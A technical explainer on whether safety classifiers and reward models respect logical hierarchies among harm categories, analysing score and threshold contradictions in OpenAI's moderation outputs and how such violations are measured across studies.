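# Logical coherence in safety classifiers and reward models

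## Safety categories, scores and the hierarchy constraint

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text or images for harmful content, usually with a separate score for each kind of harm, such as hate, violence or self-harm. Some of these categories contain narrower ones. For example, threatening hate is a kind of hate, so any text in the narrower category also belongs to the wider one. A classifier is coherent when its outputs respect all such logical relations among its labels. The design of many classifiers does not enforce this.

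Apidog's *Moderations* and Apifox's *Create moderation*, both copies of OpenAI's moderation reference, give identical figures for an early model's response to the sentence "I want to kill them." The model, text-moderation-001, scored "hate" at 0.227 and did not flag it, but scored "hate/threatening", OpenAI's category for threatening hate, at 0.413 and flagged it. A sentence can't be threatening hate without being hate, so at least one of these judgments must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the scores. Since the sentence never identifies "them", a careful human reader might well reject both labels and classify it as violence, which the model scored at 0.922.

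### Classifiers, guardrails and reward models

A safety classifier gives each category a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes the score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. The classifier flags the category if the score reaches a threshold. OpenAI's service returns its own flags with the raw scores, and the threshold for those flags need not be 0.5. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer reported that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. Developers can also ignore the flags and write their own rules. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* adds a separate check for a violence score above 0.5.

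Such a score can safely be treated as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 truly have the label. A discussion thread titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes older OpenAI documentation warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide no longer includes this warning, but it does not call the scores probabilities either.

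*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the safety classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which can be used to moderate, evaluate and guide other models. A guardrail model is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. Some guardrail models produce scores. *R²-Guard* (2024), for example, computes a probability for each harm category and another for the overall label "unsafe". Others respond in words. *ThinkGuard* (2025) is prompted to call a conversation "safe" or "unsafe", list any violated categories, and explain its judgment. Whoever runs the system decides how to act on the result. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, for instance to send a message to a human reviewer, and not as automatic grounds for blocking it.

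A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses, and training then adjusts the language model towards the higher-rated ones. A guardrail error lets one harmful message through or blocks one harmless message, whereas a reward model error can become part of how the trained model behaves everywhere.

### OpenAI's moderation categories

OpenAI's taxonomy is a convenient running example because the company publishes both the definitions and the scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories for the current model, which accepts text and images. The names suggest that six are parents and seven are children, where a child is a narrower category that lies wholly inside its parent. The definitions support this containment better for some pairs than for others.

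| Parent | Child | What marks out the child | Inside the parent by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | hate/threatening | violence or serious harm towards the targeted group | yes |
| harassment | harassment/threatening | violence or serious harm towards any target | yes |
| sexual | sexual/minors | a person under 18 | yes |
| violence | violence/graphic | graphic detail | yes |
| illicit | illicit/violent | references to violence or to procuring a weapon | yes, but see below |
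| self-harm | self-harm/instructions | encouragement, instructions or advice | mostly |
| self-harm | self-harm/intent | a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to | unclear |

The hate pair fits the hierarchy most clearly. The parent covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on race, religion, disability or another trait on a fixed list. Hateful remarks about a group outside the list, such as chess players, count as harassment. The child covers "hateful content that also includes" violence or serious harm towards the group. Because the child's definition adds a condition to the parent's, any text that meets the child's definition also meets the parent's.

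The hierarchy is less clear for self-harm, where the parent category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm. Someone who writes that they plan to hurt themselves tonight has expressed intent but has hardly promoted or encouraged self-harm, and whether a stated plan "depicts" an act is debatable. A model that scores this message higher on intent than on self-harm may be applying the definitions correctly. Instructions with no encouragement raise the same doubt, though less strongly.

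Whether the illicit pair is nested depends on which page one reads. The developer document limits the child to the same types of content as the parent, with violence or weapons added. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference for programmers, extends the child to advice on procuring any weapon. Buying a weapon is legal in many places, so advice on a lawful purchase could belong to the child but not to the parent. Counting contradictions requires first settling which pairs are nested, and only the first four rows of the table avoid this problem.

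Markov and colleagues divided some categories into subcategories to capture severity, since a call to kill everyone in a group can have different repercussions from a claim that the group is dishonest. They also found that subcategories reduced disagreement among labellers. Their 2022 model predicted eight categories: five at the top level, plus the most severe subcategory from each of sexual content, hate and violence. They split undesired hate content into two groups, one for threats and calls for violence, the other for derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements.

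OpenAI's document also reports the current model's area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, for each category. AUPRC measures how well the scores separate positives from negatives across all thresholds, and its best possible value is 1. Hate gets 0.790 and hate/threatening 0.711, and all seven child categories have a lower AUPRC than their parents. One cannot infer anything about coherence from these figures, because AUPRC depends only on the order in which a category's scores rank the inputs. Halving every hate score would leave the AUPRC for hate unchanged but create many contradictions with hate/threatening.

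### Why a child cannot be likelier than its parent

The hierarchy constraint requires anything that belongs to a child category to belong to its parent as well. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) states it for hierarchies of any depth, including those in which a category has several parents, so an item in a category must also belong to all of that category's ancestors. For example, when radiological images are labelled, "stomach" belongs to "gastrointestinal system", so the labels "respiratory system, stomach" are incomplete without "gastrointestinal system".

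The numerical form follows in one step. Let A be the child, B the parent and x the input. Anything in B is either in A or in the part of B outside A, and never in both, so

P(B | x) = P(A | x) + P(B and not A | x).

The last term is a probability and cannot be negative, so P(A | x) ≤ P(B | x) for every x. For hate, the last term is the probability that a text is hateful but not threatening. The scores for "I want to kill them" would make this probability 0.227 − 0.413 = −0.186, which is impossible.

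The inequality compares two categories on a single input, so it doesn't limit how scores compare across inputs. The scores measure confidence, not severity. In an example from Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which is coherent even though a reader may find the second sentence more severe.

One fair objection is that the laws of probability need not apply to scores that are not probabilities. If hate and hate/threatening were scored on separate scales, 0.413 against 0.227 would be no more contradictory than a Fahrenheit reading above a Celsius one. This is some reason not to read much into raw scores, particularly small differences between them. But the opening example is still contradictory, because the flags contradict each other too, and a flag has no scale. A developer who applies the same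 cut-off to both scores is also treating the two scales as one.

Calibrating each category separately would not enforce the hierarchy constraint either. Suppose 50 of 100 texts are hateful. A hate classifier that scores every text at 0.5 is calibrated, since half of the texts are hateful. Suppose a classifier for threatening hate scores 20 of the texts at 0.9, of which 18 are threatening, and scores the other 80, none of them threatening, at 0. It is also calibrated. Yet on those 20 texts, the child category, threatening hate, scores 0.9, while its parent, hate, scores 0.5.

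A classifier can be coherent and still be wrong. One that scored every category at 0 on every input would always satisfy the constraint but never detect anything. OpenAI's service behaves this way in one narrow case. Its sexual category covers images, but sexual/minors covers only text, and OpenAI states that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in text-only categories. The sexual/minors score for such an image therefore cannot exceed the sexual score, regardless of what the image shows.

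### Score violations and decision violations

The opening example violates the constraint in both its scores and its flags. A score violation occurs when the child's score is higher than the parent's, and the violation margin is the difference between them. A decision violation occurs when the classifier, after applying its thresholds, flags the child but not the parent. The invented scores below show how a score violation can occur without a decision violation when both categories have a threshold of 0.5.

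| Text | hate | hate/threatening | Violation margin | Flags at 0.5 | Decision violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | none | both | no |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | both | no |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | child only | yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | neither | no |

Texts 2, 3 and 4 all have incoherent scores, but someone who saw only the flags would notice the problem in text 3 alone. If the shared threshold is raised to 0.65, text 3 loses its only flag, the child's, and no longer has a decision violation. Text 2 keeps the child's flag but loses the parent's, so it now has a decision violation. At 0.25, only text 4 has one. The model is the same at all three settings. *Moderations*, another copy of OpenAI's reference, prints a real response with the same pattern as text 2, in which a later model scored harassment at 0.522 and harassment/threatening at 0.569 and flagged both.

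In general, a shared threshold t produces a decision violation exactly when

parent's score < t ≤ child's score.

Such a t exists exactly when the child's score is higher than the parent's, and the range of such thresholds is as wide as the violation margin. For "I want to kill them" the range runs from just above 0.227 up to 0.413. So coherent scores guarantee coherent decisions at every shared threshold, and no weaker condition does. This is why Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz define a violation on the scores, without reference to a threshold. This matters in practice because the people who train a classifier often do not choose the thresholds that its users apply.

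Coherent scores can still produce contradictory flags when categories have different thresholds. Suppose hate scores 0.45 and hate/threatening scores 0.40, which is coherent, but the operator flags hate at 0.5 and hate/threatening at 0.3. The classifier then flags only the child category. Coherent scores rule this out only if the parent's threshold is no higher than the child's. Operators have a sensible reason to set the child's threshold lower, since missing a threat is usually worse than missing an insult, and a lower threshold catches more threats. They can do this without contradiction if they flag the parent whenever they flag the child.

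How much a decision violation matters depends on which flags people review. The model flagged "I want to kill them" as threatening hate but not as hate, so a team would have missed it if they reviewed only messages flagged as hate, but not if they reviewed every message with any flag.

### "Unsafe", severity levels and preferences

That second team is relying on another constraint, that a text belonging to any harm category is unsafe. P(unsafe | x) must therefore be at least as large as the probability of the most likely category. If "unsafe" covers only the listed categories, P(unsafe | x) also cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. For example, if the only two categories have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, P(unsafe | x) must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. OpenAI defines its service's overall flag as whether any category has been flagged, so the service's decisions always satisfy the constraint.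 A guardrail that learned its "unsafe" score as a separate output would not be guaranteed to satisfy it.

Severity scales contain a hierarchy too, though a less obvious one. Microsoft, in its guide to the Azure AI Content Safety service, rates text from 0 to 7 in each of four harm categories. It would be a mistake to read the levels themselves as nested. For hate, the description of level 2 includes positive characterisation of identity groups, while level 6 includes appeals to take action against them, and a text at level 6 plainly does not belong at level 2. What nests is the statement "severity of at least k". A text at level 6 has a severity of at least 4 and therefore of at least 2, so

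P(severity ≥ 6 | x) ≤ P(severity ≥ 4 | x) ≤ P(severity ≥ 2 | x).

A classifier that returns a single severity number cannot break this chain. Microsoft's optional coarser scale, which merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6, keeps the order, so it cannot break the chain either. Contradictions become possible when a model estimates separately, for each level k, whether severity is at least k, as it might with one output per severity band.

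A reward model's preferences should also be transitive. If it prefers response X to response Y, and Y to Z, it should prefer X to Z. A model that gives each response a single fixed score and prefers the higher one satisfies this automatically, because numbers are ordered. A model that compares two responses at a time and picks a winner can violate it, for example by preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

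## Why classifiers break their own hierarchies

### Separate output heads

A classifier can score a subcategory above its parent category if it computes the two scores separately. Markov and colleagues replaced the final layer of a pretrained GPT model with eight small networks, or heads, one for each category or subcategory. Each head takes the same internal representation of the text, passes it through 256 hidden units and outputs one number. No head receives another head's output, and the paper describes no rule or training penalty that links the score for threatening hate to the score for hate.

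The team chose separate heads because they needed fewer parameters than one deeper network with eight outputs and caused less interference between categories. Developers want this for most pairs of categories, since learning to detect sexual content shouldn't disturb the scores for self-harm. Hate and threatening hate are different, because the child's score ought to constrain the parent's. But the single network wouldn't have guaranteed coherence either, since its eight outputs could also have contradicted each other.

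Separate heads allow violations but don't necessarily make them common. The heads share almost the whole network, and text correctly labelled as threatening hate is also labelled as hate, so the two scores tend to rise together. OpenAI's API reference includes a sample response from the current model in which harassment scores 0.819 and harassment/threatening 0.805. All seven subcategories score below their parent categories in that response, though it is only one example.

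Whether two heads agree depends on what each has learned, and the child category's head has far fewer positive examples to learn from. In random samples of production traffic, Markov and colleagues found hate in 0.17% of texts and threatening hate in 0.03%. To find more, they used active learning. They scored a large pool of texts with an earlier version of the model, then sent for labelling a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores in some category, and texts with scores near 0.5. Of the selected texts, 3.09% contained hate and 0.67% contained threatening hate, which were 18.2 and 22.3 times the rates in the random samples.

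There is little evidence that active learning inflates the child's scores relative to the parent's. Each selection method picked only about 6,000 texts over three rounds, so 0.03% would be about two texts, and the gap between 18.2 and 22.3 could easily be chance. Selecting texts by their scores also doesn't change whether a given text is hateful. If the labels on the selected texts nest, a model that learned them perfectly would be coherent.

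A more likely cause is that the heads learn imperfectly, and in different ways. An earlier version of the model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired. Suppose a hate head relies too much on group names, while a threatening-hate head relies too much on violent verbs. "I want to kill them" has a violent verb but names no group, so it would score higher on threatening hate than on the parent category, hate, as it did in the opening example. This explanation is a guess. The model in that example returned seven categories, not the paper's eight, so it may have differed in other ways too.

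There is better evidence that the same change in training can improve the child's head while making the parent's worse. Markov and colleagues trained a model on public and synthetic texts, then added a technique that trains the model to ignore differences between those texts and production traffic. On production data, AUPRC for hate fell from 0.551 to 0.476, while AUPRC for threatening hate rose slightly from 0.570 to 0.577. AUPRC doesn't measure coherence, but if the parent's head gets worse while the child's holds steady, there are probably more texts that only the child's head detects. The team audited its labels and reported its results one category at a time, which would not reveal such contradictions.

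### Separate thresholds

Real services set thresholds category by category, which can produce contradictory flags even when the scores are coherent. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a test suite for language models, reports that in January 2024 OpenAI's moderation service used a different threshold for each of its 11 categories and subcategories. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that all the services it audited divide hate speech into subcategories, and notes that the thresholds for these can vary. OpenAI's current guide doesn't list its thresholds, so outsiders can't look up whether any subcategory has a lower threshold than its parent category.

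A lower threshold for the child need not be a deliberate choice. Developers often choose thresholds to maximise F1, a measure that combines how many flags are correct with how many true cases the classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all true cases).

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a text a score of s. Flagging that text adds, on average, 2s to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves, so a category that is harder to detect gets a lower threshold.

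Suppose the best F1 is 0.8 for hate and 0.5 for threatening hate. The thresholds are half of these, 0.4 and 0.25. If a text has a 35% chance of being hateful and a 30% chance of being threatening hate, the classifier flags it as threatening hate but not as hate, even though both scores are exactly right. The same paper warns that this link between threshold and F1 can have undesirable effects when a classifier has many labels.

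OpenAI has not said how it sets its thresholds. However, all its child categories have a lower AUPRC than their parents, which suggests (but doesn't prove) that their best F1 would be lower too. If so, tuning each category for F1 would set the children's thresholds below the parents'.

### Categories that do not nest

Some apparent violations aren't classifier errors, because the "child" category isn't entirely contained in the "parent". The most doubtful case in OpenAI's taxonomy is self-harm/intent, which covers a speaker's own plans or actions.

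Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks to see whether any would capture a child telling a chatbot about abuse. They did not test whether categories nest, but they did record what each definition describes. They classed 12 of OpenAI's 13 categories, including self-harm, as describing a model's output, and the remaining one, self-harm/intent, as describing the user's own state.

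This supports the doubt about nesting but doesn't settle it, because two categories can describe different kinds of thing and still nest. For example, "letters written by doctors" describes the writer, but every such letter is still a letter. The boundaries between Egal and Taskin's classes are also unclear. They put the self-harm category from Aegis, NVIDIA's safety taxonomy, under output, although the category's definition explicitly includes expressions of intent.

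The wording of the parent category matters because a plain statement such as "I'm going to hurt myself tonight" would be classified quite differently under the collected definitions.

| Taxonomy | What its self-harm category covers | Is the statement included? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Aegis | encouragement, methods or advice, and expressions of intent | yes |
| Azure AI Content Safety | language related to deliberately hurting one's own body | probably |
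| OpenAI | content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | depends on "depicts" |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm | no |

So self-harm/intent would be a true child of the Aegis category, but not of the one in Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models. OpenAI's wording is unclear on this, perhaps because the company added self-harm/intent after the parent category was defined. Markov and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy listed no subcategories of self-harm and defined the category as graphic description of self-harm or support for it. That definition was written without self-harm/intent in mind, so the subcategory may not fit inside it.

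If labellers follow definitions that don't nest, the training data will contain texts labelled with the child category but not the parent. Forcing a model's scores to follow the hierarchy would then make them less accurate, at least by those definitions.

Category names also don't reliably show which categories nest inside others. The Aegis category "Threat" is not a subset of "Violence", because its definition includes threats of loss as well as bodily injury. A threat to ruin someone financially, for example, falls under "Threat" but not "Violence".

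### Separate tasks

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of guardrail models with a much larger hierarchy of 996 labels: 16 at the top level, 126 in the middle and 854 at the bottom. The hierarchy groups related topics, but a label isn't always a strict subset of the one above it. For example, the label for trauma disclosures is under "acute distress", which is under "self-harm and suicide". Someone can describe a trauma without mentioning self-harm.

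Opir takes the text and a list of candidate labels as input and computes a score for each label. It converts each score into a probability independently of the others, then assigns every label whose probability reaches the threshold. The overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is a separate task, in which the model divides the probability between the two options and picks the more probable one.

These outputs are linked because the tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numerical representations. The encoder also processes all the candidate labels at once, so the presence of "hate and discrimination" on the list can influence the score for "identity-based threats". These links may well encourage agreement, but nothing in the scoring formulas prevents a child from outscoring its parent, and the published training settings include no penalty for it. Because a label's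 score may depend on which other labels are on the list, an operator who scores parents in one run and children in another may not be able to compare the results.

The verdict doesn't have to match the categories either. Opir can classify a message as safe and still assign it a violence label. It can also assign both "violence and physical harm" and "safe and benign" to the same message, because "safe and benign" is one of the 16 top-level categories and each is scored independently. The usual rule that any category makes a text unsafe therefore needs an exception for "safe and benign".

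An operator could make matters worse by using a fast model for verdicts and a slower one for categories. The smaller "edge" versions of Opir give only the safe/unsafe verdict, and the English one takes about 9 milliseconds on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 26 for the largest multi-task version. On the toxicity labels of ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the edge model's F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.43 and the large model's was 0.83, so the two must disagree on many texts. Stepanov and Smechov evaluated verdicts and categories separately, so their results don't show how often the two conflict.

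### Calibrated scores can contradict each other

Calibrated scores can still break the hierarchy constraint, as the earlier example of 100 texts showed. Calibration is a property of one category's scores across many inputs, whereas the constraint compares two categories on a single input. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its current model's scores more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. If so, it is harder to dismiss a violation by arguing that the parent and child use unrelated scales.

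Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, half of type 1 and half of type 2. In type 1, the parent and child labels are both true 80% of the time and otherwise both false. In type 2, the parent is true 20% of the time and the child is never true. Only the child's head can distinguish the two types.

| Type | Inputs | Parent true | Child true | Parent's score | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
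| 1 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The parent's head scores every input at 0.5, and the parent is true for 500 of the 1,000 inputs, so the head is calibrated. The child's head is also calibrated, because 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 belong to the child and none of the inputs it scores at 0 do. But on every type 1 input, the child's score is 0.3 higher than the parent's, so the two heads violate the constraint on half of all inputs.

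The contradiction arises because the heads use different information. The child's score is the probability of the child given the type of input, while the parent's score doesn't take the type into account and so averages 80% and 20%. If both heads grouped inputs the same way and gave the true frequency within each group, the contradiction would disappear, because the child can't be true more often than the parent in any group.

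Here the parent's score is wrong, since it should be 0.8 on type 1. If the heads' abilities are swapped on the same inputs, the child's score is wrong instead. The parent's head can now distinguish the types and correctly gives them 0.8 and 0.2, while the child's head can't, so it gives every input 0.4, the child's overall frequency. Both heads are still calibrated, and their scores again violate the constraint on half of the inputs. This time the violations are on type 2, where the parent scores 0.2 and the child scores 0.4 when it should score 0.

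If the categories really nest, a score violation proves that at least one of the two scores is not the true probability given the input. It doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. The child category's rarity is not enough reason to assume that its score is the wrong one. When Markov and colleagues trained on public, synthetic and production data together, the child category, threatening hate, reached an AUPRC of 0.851 on production texts, slightly above the 0.843 for hate. To find the faulty score, someone has to label a sample of the inputs where the child outscores the parent, and compare both scores with how often each label is true.

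## How violations are counted and how common they are

Anyone who can query a classifier can count the contradictions among its scores, although finding out which of two contradictory scores is wrong takes labelled data. Deciding what to count is harder, because several measures are reasonable and they can give very different figures for the same classifier.

### Measures and denominators

Suppose an auditor sends N inputs to a classifier whose categories include K nested pairs of parent and child. For each input and each pair, let

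m = max(0, child's score − parent's score).

This is the violation margin, or zero if the scores are coherent. The table applies the main measures to the four invented texts that earlier showed the difference between score violations and decision violations. All four involve the same pair of categories, hate and hate/threatening, each with a threshold of 0.5. Their margins are 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10.

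| Measure | Formula | Result for the four texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with any violation | inputs with m > 0 for at least one pair / N | 3/4 = 75% |
| Share of pairs violated | cases of m > 0 / (N × K) | 3/4 = 75% |
| Mean violation margin | sum of m / cases of m > 0 | 0.4/3 = 0.13 |
| Mean of m, zeros included | sum of m / (N × K) | 0.4/4 = 0.10 |
| Decision-violation rate, all inputs | child-only flags / (N × K) | 1/4 = 25% |
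| Decision-violation rate, child flags | child-only flags / all child flags | 1/3 = 33% |

The first two rows agree only because there is one pair. If there were seven pairs, each violated independently on 2% of inputs, about 13% of inputs would have at least one violation. A larger taxonomy therefore looks worse on the first measure even if its individual pairs are no less coherent.

The mean violation margin, with zeros included, equals the decision-violation rate averaged over all shared thresholds, because each margin is the width of the range of shared thresholds that produce a decision violation. This makes it a sensible summary for an auditor who doesn't know what thresholds people will use.

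The choice of denominator matters most when the child category is rare. Markov and colleagues found threatening hate in 0.03% of production texts, or about 300 in a million. Suppose a classifier flags exactly those 300 as threatening hate but fails to flag 60 of them as hate. Suppose also that on 400,000 harmless texts both scores are below 0.001, with the threatening-hate score slightly higher than the hate score. The classifier then has score violations on 40% of texts and decision violations on 0.006% of texts, while 20% of the texts it flags as threatening hate lack a hate flag. The 20% figure matters to a team that reviews only texts flagged as hate, because the team would never see that share of the detected threats.

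### Violations far below the threshold

Yang and Howe (2022), in *Surj*, noted that earlier researchers had designed networks to avoid violations without checking whether any occurred. They proposed a count called Global Hierarchy Violation, which compares each category with all its ancestors, not just its direct parent, and counts the pairs in which the ancestor has the lower score. In their example, category A contains B and C, B contains D and E, and C contains F, which makes eight pairs. D and E both score higher than B, and E also scores higher than A, so the count is 3 out of 8. Counting only direct parents would give 2 out of 5.

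The count ignores how high the scores are, as Yang and Howe acknowledge. The same pattern among very low scores also gives a count of 3, even though no category's score would be near a typical threshold of about 0.5.

A sample response in OpenAI's guide shows how misleading this can be. The current model scored a frame from a war film at 0.0012 for harassment and 0.0022 for harassment/threatening, which is one violation among seven pairs, or 14%. But the response also lists the input types each score applies to. The list is empty for both harassment categories because the service doesn't check images for harassment, so the two scores behind the violation don't measure anything.

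*Ontologue* (Yang, Herman and Howe, NeurIPS 2022) divides the count by the number of pairs and reports the result for six methods. The task was to assign Wikipedia abstracts to categories in four hierarchies. The table gives averages over ten runs for four of the methods: an ordinary neural network, Surj (Yang and Howe's own method), a decision-tree method called CLUS-HMC, and Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's network, which is designed so that a child can't score higher than its parent.

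| Hierarchy | Categories | Ordinary network | Surj | CLUS-HMC | Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 395 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Engineering | 587 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Law | 958 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Main topics | 147 | 3.8% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

These rates are shares of pairs, so even a low rate can mean several violations per abstract. In a hierarchy of 395 categories, which has at least 394 pairs, a rate of 1.3% means an average of five or more. We can't tell from these rates whether most abstracts contain a violation or whether nearly all the violations are in the blind spot. The second is possible because most of several hundred categories will score close to zero on any given abstract.

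The last column is odd, because a network that is coherent by design should score exactly zero. Yang and Howe had found no violations for it on eight gene-function datasets whose categories form a tree. Wikipedia categories can have several parents, and the measure treats whichever category is closer to the top as the ancestor. If a category has one parent near the top and another deep in the hierarchy, it may be closer to the top than the deep parent. The measure would then count correctly ordered scores as a violation. This may explain the figures, although Surj had no violations on other hierarchies with multiple parents. Alternatively, the tests may have omitted the step that guarantees coherence. Either way, differences of less than a percentage point in this table deserve little weight.

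### Violations that developers have recorded

Real violations by OpenAI's models are easy to find because developers paste the models' full responses into the company's forum. One developer posted text-moderation-006's scores for the sentence "I kill your with axe". The model flagged harassment/threatening (0.475) but not harassment (0.404). This is the same kind of decision violation as in the earlier "I want to kill them" example, but from a later model.

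In *Something wrong in text moderation API*, a developer tested how small edits change the scores. One text scored 0.646 for sexual and 0.612 for sexual/minors. Adding the irrelevant word "kittens" to the end raised the scores to 0.912 and 0.938, which made the pair incoherent. A hostile text that a developer sent to another of the older models produced two violations, both by very small margins.

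| Input | Parent's score | Child's score | Violation margin | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to kill them" | hate 0.227 | hate/threatening 0.413 | 0.186 | child only |
| "I kill your with axe" | harassment 0.404 | harassment/threatening 0.475 | 0.070 | child only |
| Text ending in "kittens" | sexual 0.912 | sexual/minors 0.938 | 0.025 | not listed by category |
| Hostile text | hate 0.9658 | hate/threatening 0.9679 | 0.0022 | not listed by category |
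| Same hostile text | harassment 0.9943 | harassment/threatening 0.9949 | 0.0006 | not listed by category |
| "I kill your with axe" | hate 0.00043 | hate/threatening 0.00049 | 0.00006 | neither |

These examples show that violations occurred in several models and at every level of score, but they can't be used to estimate how often violations occur. Developers posted the responses because they had questions about other languages, evasion or surprisingly low scores, and nobody counted the coherent responses that weren't posted. Violations among scores near 1 matter less, since any ordinary threshold would flag both categories.

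There is less evidence for OpenAI's current model. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which uses the model to grade suicide risk in text, takes the higher of the self-harm and self-harm/intent scores as its main signal. If self-harm/intent never scored higher than self-harm, this would be the same as using the self-harm score alone, so the choice suggests that it sometimes does. But the choice may just be a precaution, and this is the pair in which it is most doubtful that one category is contained in the other.

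### The missing audit

No published audit appears to give a violation rate for any safety or toxicity classifier. The closest studies measured other things. *Lost in Moderation* sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and assessed their accuracy, their fairness and explanations of their scores. If the responses still exist, someone could check them for coherence with very little work. *ThinkGuard* notes that Llama Guard 2, one of Meta's guardrail models, sometimes produces conflicting outputs with repeated and erroneous labels, but gives only examples, with no rate.

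Decision violations can be counted on the public Jigsaw dataset, whose six labels for Wikipedia comments include "toxic" and "severe toxic". To demonstrate a tool for visualising errors, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022), in *NEO*, tested a simple classifier that predicted each label separately on 47,872 comments, then cross-tabulated its predictions for these two labels. The decision violations in such a table are the comments predicted to be severely toxic but not toxic, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. It does report that the classifier found only about 2,000 of some 5,000 toxic comments. With so many misses on the parent label, decision violations could well be common.

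Such cases may not be violations. Görtler and colleagues call the broader label "mild toxic", and *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) describes some comments as belonging to either "toxic" or "severe toxic", as though the two were alternatives. If "toxic" means only mildly toxic, a severely toxic comment doesn't belong there and the constraint doesn't apply. Anyone with the data could check whether annotators ever labeled a comment "severe toxic" but not "toxic".

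### Rates from other fields

The measured rates all come from outside content moderation, and the highest is from autonomous driving. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical rules for a dataset of 22 driving videos. Models assign each object in the videos some of 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. One rule is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. The team trained six models on the videos without the rules and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, and this rose to 99% at 0.9.

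These figures barely measure violations of hierarchies, because the paper's statistics imply that only one of the 243 rules has the parent-child form "if A, then B". Another 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, and 26 offer alternatives, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The remaining two require every object to have a type, and everything except a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks both of those, and most of the models' predictions broke roughly two rules. Much of the 99% may therefore come from the models assigning too few labels to objects, which would also explain why the rate rises with the threshold.

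ROAD-R's finding that accuracy is a poor guide to coherence probably does carry over. The RCGRU model was more accurate than the C2D model, with a mean average precision of 30.8 against 27.6, but it broke more rules.

A medical example in *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) is closer in form to a harm hierarchy. A patient who falls ill within one year has also fallen ill within five, so the predicted risk should never decrease as the period gets longer. The paper plots the share of samples on which models break this rule, which corresponds to the first measure in the table above.

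Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide the largest tests on true hierarchies. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, put about a million multiple-choice questions to such models. For each image, the model chose from four options at every level of a taxonomy, such as the order, family, genus and species of a bird, with a separate question for each level. The wrong options were the labels that a separate model judged most similar to the image. Tan and colleagues report leaf accuracy, the share of images for which the model chose the right narrowest category, and hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), the share for which it was right at every level. From these one can calculate how often a model gets the narrowest category right but contradicts it higher up:

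share contradicted = (leaf accuracy − HCA) / leaf accuracy.

For GPT-4o on plants, this is (62.95 − 35.53) / 62.95, or 44%.

| Taxonomy | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 44% | 40% |
| Animals (iNaturalist) | 33% | 34% |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 21% | 20% |
| Artefacts (ImageNet) | 68% | 75% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 6% | 12% |

The calculation counts an image as contradicted if the model gets any higher level wrong, so deep taxonomies look worse. The plant taxonomy has five levels above the species, and if errors at these levels were independent, an error rate of about 11% at each would produce the 44%. The 11% is a fairer comparison for harm categories, which usually have only one level above the subcategory. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) says the all-or-nothing approach may be "overly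 strict" and adds a conditional measure that gives credit for each ancestor separately. A model that gets three of four ancestors right scores 0 on the strict measure and 75% on the conditional one.

Violation rates seem to depend as much on the taxonomy as on the model. Tan and colleagues also ran a text-only version of their test, giving the model the name of the narrowest category instead of the image. GPT-4o still got at least one broader category wrong for 58% of the artefacts, but for only 1% of the bird species. Biologists have agreed on how to classify a blue jay, but the classification of household objects is more debatable, so some of the artefact "errors" may be reasonable answers. Category pairs whose relationship is debatable, such as self-harm and self-harm/intent, could inflate a safety classifier's violation rate in the same way.

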